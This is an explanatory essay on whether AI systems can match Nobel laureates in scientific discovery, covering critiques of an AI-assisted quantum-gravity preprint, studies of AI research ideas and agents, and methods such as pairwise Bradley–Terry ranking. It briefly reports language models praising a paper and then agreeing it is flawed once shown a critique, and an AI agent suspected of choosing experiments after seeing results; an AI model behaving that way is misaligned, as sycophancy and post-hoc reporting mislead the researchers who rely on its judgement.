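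Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, thinks the preprint comes nowhere near a theory of quantum gravity and solves none of the serious problems. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer finds no testable hypothesis in it and sees a large overlap with published ideas. Woit dismisses it as worthless, partly because he has looked through thousands of papers with similar claims and none has held up. That track record is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't show that any particular step in the preprint is wrong.

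iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian article, summarises a more specific objection from a separate critique. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. The critic argues that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory has this property but never shows that a consistent theory with all the required properties exists. If so, the finite answers could belong to a theory that isn't a theory of gravity, and there is no Lean proof to settle the question. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that the preprint covers only empty space, without matter, and that one important step rests on an argument that a footnote calls heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven.

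Oppenheim defends a rival theory, so he isn't neutral either. He also had Claude review the preprint, and it listed more than a dozen problems. Such a list is weak evidence until a physicist has checked it. Oppenheim himself, writing as superposer in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, described a paper in Nature that language models praise until somebody gives them a critique of it, and then agree is fatally flawed.

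It is also unclear how much of the theory is Astra's. Chandrasekaran credits "several of the calculations and proofs" to months of back-and-forth work with the model, but doesn't identify them. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he said in October that on a different paper he had chosen the question, set the physical assumptions and judged which answers mattered, while the AI agents did calculations, tried alternatives and reviewed arguments. If he worked the same way here, the decisive ideas were probably his.

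A complete log might not settle this, because there would be so much to read. The project's 400 million tokens are roughly 300 million words. Much of this is probably the same text passing through the model repeatedly, but reading even a tenth of it would take someone about eight months at eight hours a day.

In an earlier paper, by contrast, the AI's contribution is clear but the physics is in doubt. The paper discusses possible changes to the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, and its central idea came from an AI. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, writes that he would be impressed if one of his graduate students had thought of the idea. But Oppenheim objects that the paper's test doesn't apply to the theories it is supposed to test, and Kajuri also finds that the AI had gaps in its knowledge of earlier work.

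### Solutions, laws and frameworks

Michael Shalyt and his co-authors, in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting protein shapes and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for dark matter, some particle amplitudes |
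| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

A July 2026 assessment concluded that no AI had made a discovery in Category C. It attributes this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth pursuing, rather than to a lack of creativity, because a large enough search will turn up plenty of new ideas. Good physicists have an intuition for which ideas are promising but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from.

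The nine-loop calculation supports their view. Claude correctly judged which problem it could solve, but von Hippel had already identified which problems were worth solving, which is the other half of the skill they describe.

Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. People first found patterns, such as those behind calendars that predicted eclipses, then laws, then principles. Early AI systems looked for equations, but the most successful recent ones, such as AlphaFold, predict without explaining. The results on gluons and gravitons don't fit this trend, because they are explicit formulas that a physicist can read and check.

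None of the later results clearly overturns the July verdict. The nine-loop amplitude belongs in Category A, and Craig's preprint extends another physicist's method. In October OpenAI announced a proof that certain theories of the kind used in particle physics exist as exact mathematical objects, which physicists had long assumed without proof. According to Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the company expected the proof to begin making quantum field theory, the framework of particle physics, mathematically rigorous. If the proof holds, it will be valuable, but it will strengthen an existing framework rather than introduce a new one. After OpenAI's advisers released the 1,147-page manuscript, Woit found few new ideas in it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he objects that OpenAI's claimed completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leaves out the Higgs field.

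The quantum-gravity preprint is the only candidate that might belong in Category C. It belongs there only if it is correct, its framework is new rather than a combination of existing ones, and Astra came up with that framework. All three conditions are currently doubtful.

However, a system can match a laureate without reaching Category C. Shalyt and colleagues put the invention of the transistor in Category A, along with Robert Laughlin's account of how electrons behave in a strong magnetic field, and both won Nobel Prizes. The mechanism for which Peter Higgs and François Englert won is in Category B. Giorgio Parisi's theory of disordered magnets, which won him a share of the 2021 prize, is in Category C. An AI system that made discoveries only in Category A could therefore satisfy the discovery reading, provided that they were important enough and the decisive ideas were its own.

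## How experts judge the importance and originality of AI research

The Nobel committees rely on specialists' opinions to judge how important a discovery is, often decades after the work, because no instrument can measure importance. Specialists can also judge an AI system's research as soon as it appears. The best studies of such early judgements come from computer science, where researchers can find out in weeks rather than years whether an idea works.

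### Ideas on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a language model's ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They paid 49 researchers, mostly PhD students, $300 each for one idea, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the best five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, produced ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small check, experts could tell the two kinds apart only half the time, no better than guessing. 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where any idea came from.

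On a ten-point scale, the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 against 4.84). The AI ideas scored a little lower for feasibility and a little higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant.

The novelty result compares the model's ideas with researchers' typical ideas, so it doesn't show that the model had better ideas than good researchers have at their best. Of the 49 participants, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. A laureate's reputation rests on her best idea. The model also had the advantage of selection, because it generated 4,000 ideas per topic and then ranked them. But only about 200 were distinct, so most of the extra attempts were wasted, much as they were on the Erdős problems.

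The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers at two leading AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty and excitement but had almost no correlation with feasibility (0.10), so an exciting idea could score well even if the reviewers doubted it could be carried out.

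### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The group then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea from it; 19 got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers blind.

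| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

On every measure, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower by the end. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once, but it was significant on every measure except novelty when each of the 181 reviews counted separately. The second test overstates the significance of the difference, because four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about whether AI ideas are worse in general.

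Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas had an unusually high expected effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with an average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study, so their score would probably have dropped a little in any second review. But even a fall from 5.5 to 4.13 is much larger than the human ideas' fall of 0.05. People working on AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them, averaging 94 compared with 113 for the human ideas. However, the reviewers found that both groups followed their ideas about equally faithfully and wrote code of the same quality.

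This experiment provides little evidence about current models, but it gives strong reason to be wary of judging ideas before anyone has tried them. In most cases, scores from before and after execution were only weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended to excite them less than the others once the results were in. The reviewers were active researchers assessing small projects in their own field, which is an easier task than a physicist faces in judging a month-old theory of quantum gravity.

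### Six days on an unpublished question

Experts have more to judge when an AI system carries out research than when it only proposes it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ too much from the data a model was built to handle. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if it had been submitted to the conference.

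This test is closer to the same-position reading than most tests of AI research, because the agents faced a real question that other people had recently worked on, and the answer wasn't on the web or in the training data. The agents had far less time than the original researchers, who spent months on their papers, but the agents could work around the clock and start copies of themselves to help.

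The agents surveyed the literature, repaired failing rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and suspected that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that after a few signals from inside the model failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work.

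Originality received the highest mark in one review and tied for the highest in the other. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled those the original researchers had started with. The agents ran into trouble when their first experiments failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours using small or artificial datasets, and spent the rest of the week documenting a negative result. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, whereas Toth, the fictional biochemist, stayed with a doubtful result for eleven years.

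Advice from other AI systems didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to several automatic reviewers, including a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This doesn't show that models can recognise good research but can't produce it, because there were only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

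Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a better dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced underpowered experiments and nothing new. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, though the study covered only two questions, and newer models have since overtaken both of those tested. The study also did not compare the agents with humans working over the same six days. Many good PhD students would fail to produce a conference paper in that time, although they would probably not stop early with most of the money left.

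### Whether reviewers should know the author

The two reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Either fact could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which is another possible source of bias. The team published the reviews and most of the other materials so that outsiders can check their judgement.

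Blind reviewing removes the prejudice but usually brings in judges who know less about the question. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A company can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 such papers have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2, an AI system, entered three papers in blind review for a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. They reported all three, which makes that result much easier to interpret than an acceptance from an unknown number of submissions.

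A better design would combine the two approaches. Specialists who have worked on a question could review several answers to it, some by people and some by AI, all written in the same style, without knowing which were which. This would be expensive because it would mean paying several research teams to work on the same problem.

### Recognising important work

If AI systems could judge importance as well as experts, they could make such comparisons cheaply and choose better problems, which is a large part of research originality. *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely AI systems' choices match those of human specialists. Six language models proposed the main breakthroughs of 2025 and the most important open questions for 2026 in five fields, and panels of people and AI agents then voted on the shortlists. The detailed comparison covers only AI. In the last round,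 ten professors and 30 agents each had ten votes to divide among 30 candidates.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how differently two groups divide their votes, with zero meaning they divide them identically. Between the professors and the agents, it was 0.209 for past breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions. With a panel of only ten, chance alone would produce a distance of roughly 0.2 even if both groups had the same preferences, so on breakthroughs the agents were about as close to the professors as this test could show. The groups really did disagree on future questions, where seven professors but no agents voted for the question of how to build evaluation standards that reflect real-world reliability.

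The distance was lower for breakthroughs only in the last round, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as consistently lower. Among graduate students and the agents imitating them, it was slightly higher for breakthroughs, at 0.394 versus 0.370. The agents were all copies of GPT-5 with different instructions, so 30 votes from them are much less informative than 30 independent opinions.

The agreement on breakthroughs may partly reflect reputation. Language models drew up the list from highly cited papers and press coverage, so every candidate was already somewhat famous. It is far easier to agree that a famous result is important than to notice an important result before it becomes famous. A model that scored perfectly on this test might still have thrown out Toth's culture in 1991, when nothing had been written about it.

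Other evidence suggests that models are weaker judges when they can't rely on reputation. In the first study by Si and colleagues, the best AI judge matched the experts' ranking of new ideas only 53.3% of the time. The same model picked the accepted conference paper out of a pair 71.4% of the time, but those papers and decisions were already online, so it could have seen them in training. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work that found that language models' reviews focus too much on technical validity and less on novelty than experts' reviews do. A judge with that habit would help catch errors but might undervalue an unusual idea with a rough first proof.

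### Nobel discoveries compared in pairs

Scores out of ten are also hard to compare, because one reviewer's six may be another's eight. People often find it easier to say which of two things is better. In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen used this approach to ask whether science was slowing down. They showed scientists two Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was the more important contribution to understanding. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. According to Collison and Nielsen, as quoted in Nanopolitan (2018), 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs.

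The physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century did better than those from the first half, according to New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder*. The survey covered discoveries only through the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen's explanation that only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize, too few to judge the 1990s.

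In the second half of the century, the ratings in chemistry and medicine showed no clear trend, although the numbers of scientists and papers grew quickly. With more people searching, the best discovery of each decade should be more important, unless discoveries are also getting harder to make. This matters for the idea of a country of geniuses in a datacenter, because a large increase in human researchers did not visibly raise the importance of the best work.

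The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*, a hostile blog post, claims that Collison and Nielsen invited 1,000 physicists, so fewer than one in ten replied. It also claims that about a quarter of the comparisons went unanswered because the physicist didn't know one of the discoveries. The post gives no source for these figures. If they are right, the results overrepresent physicists who like surveys, and obscure discoveries were less likely to be compared. The post also complains that hardly any pair came up twice, but this matters less than it seems to because the method can combine results from different pairs. With about 80 discoveries, each would have been in 34 comparisons on average.

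### Placing an AI result on the same scale

The usual way to combine such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each discovery $i$ a positive score $s_i$. The probability that a judge prefers discovery $i$ to discovery $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the arguments for this formula, some based on general principles and others on imaginary games. Statisticians pick the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely.

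Suppose a survey has given a typical prizewinning discovery a score of 1, a weak one 0.25 and a great one 4. Physicists then compare a new AI result with the typical discovery 100 times and prefer the AI result 30 times. Its score is $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, and the formula predicts how it would do against the others:

| Prizewinning discovery | Score | Chance that a judge prefers the AI result |
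|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.25 | 63% |
| Typical | 1 | 30% |
| Great | 4 | 10% |

With only 100 comparisons, the AI result's true score could plausibly be from 0.27 to 0.64. Even at 0.27, it would be about level with the weak prizewinner. If the laureate standard is applied to discoveries, the system therefore meets it when the bar is the least important work that has won, such as an automatic lighthouse, but not when the bar is the typical winner. Unlike the phrase "Nobel-level", the survey makes this choice of bar explicit.

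The scores describe how often judges prefer one discovery to another. A score of 4 means that judges prefer the discovery to a typical one four times in five. It doesn't mean that the discovery is worth four typical ones, so adding up the scores of several hundred small mathematical results can't show that together they are as important as relativity. The model also assumes that a single ranking exists. If physicists prefer the transistor to the neutron because it is useful, the neutron to relativity because it was easier to confirm, and relativity to the transistor because it is deeper, no set of scores can fit their choices.

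Scores from different fields are comparable only if some judges compare work across those fields. If physicists compare only physics and biologists compare only biology, multiplying every biology score by ten does not change any predicted choice, because the ten cancels out of the formula. The scores therefore can't show whether a new enzyme matters more than a new particle. The people most able to make comparisons across fields, such as biophysicists, may have tastes that neither field shares. Judges within a field can also share a blind spot, as the Nobel physics committee did about theory.

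Hindsight favours the older discovery in every pair, so it would be fairer to compare the AI result with human results of the same age, most of which will never win a prize. Mathematicians could rank the main results of 2026 now, and another group could rank them again in 2036. If the AI results fell further than the human ones, as the AI ideas did once they were carried out, the first group had overrated the AI results.

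Surveys can't hide the origin of the most publicised AI results, because specialists already know where they came from. Blinding could work for less famous results. Organisers could take some of OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts, rewrite them in the style of human preprints on similar subjects, and ask specialists which paper in each of a series of pairs is more important. Specialists would then judge the results without favouring or penalising them for being a machine's work.

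Even a perfect ranking would rate discoveries rather than the ability of the scientists who made them. UnHerd quotes Paul Dirac, who shared the 1933 physics prize, as saying that between the wars "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries". If he was right, high scores are the weakest evidence of ability in the period that scored highest in the survey. An AI system that enters a field when major discoveries are within easy reach could likewise seem more capable than it is.

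### Laureates' opinions and forecasts

Dirac's remark is anecdotal, but he knew many of the physicists concerned. Other laureates have described their own discoveries. Duncan Haldane, who shared the 2016 physics prize, said that in theoretical work people stumble on big discoveries and, with luck, recognise that they have found something interesting. This fits Toth's story well. It would mean that tests of an AI should measure whether it can recognise an interesting finding, more than whether it can plan a route to a known goal.

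But people interview Haldane because he recognised the right thing. Theorists who stumbled on something important and ignored it usually don't know it, so they can't describe the experience. His account also doesn't fit every prize. Halzen planned a detector to find high-energy neutrinos and found them more than twenty years later.

Laureates' and developers' predictions about AI need even more caution, because few include a clear test of whether they were right. Clark forecast that an AI could contribute to a Nobel-worthy discovery within a year, but he didn't specify who would judge its worthiness, and the Nobel committees are unlikely to do so within the year. Kitano's goal of systems that "win a Nobel Prize by 2050" is easier to check, but it could fail merely because the rules exclude machines. A pairwise survey could settle forecasts like Clark's sooner. For instance, he could predict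 that by a given date physicists will prefer some AI-assisted result to a typical prizewinning one at least half the time.

Forecasts about AI research can be wrong even when made only a few weeks ahead. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the median estimate of the chance of a favourable review was 30%. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, whereas the agents fixed nearly all their errors.
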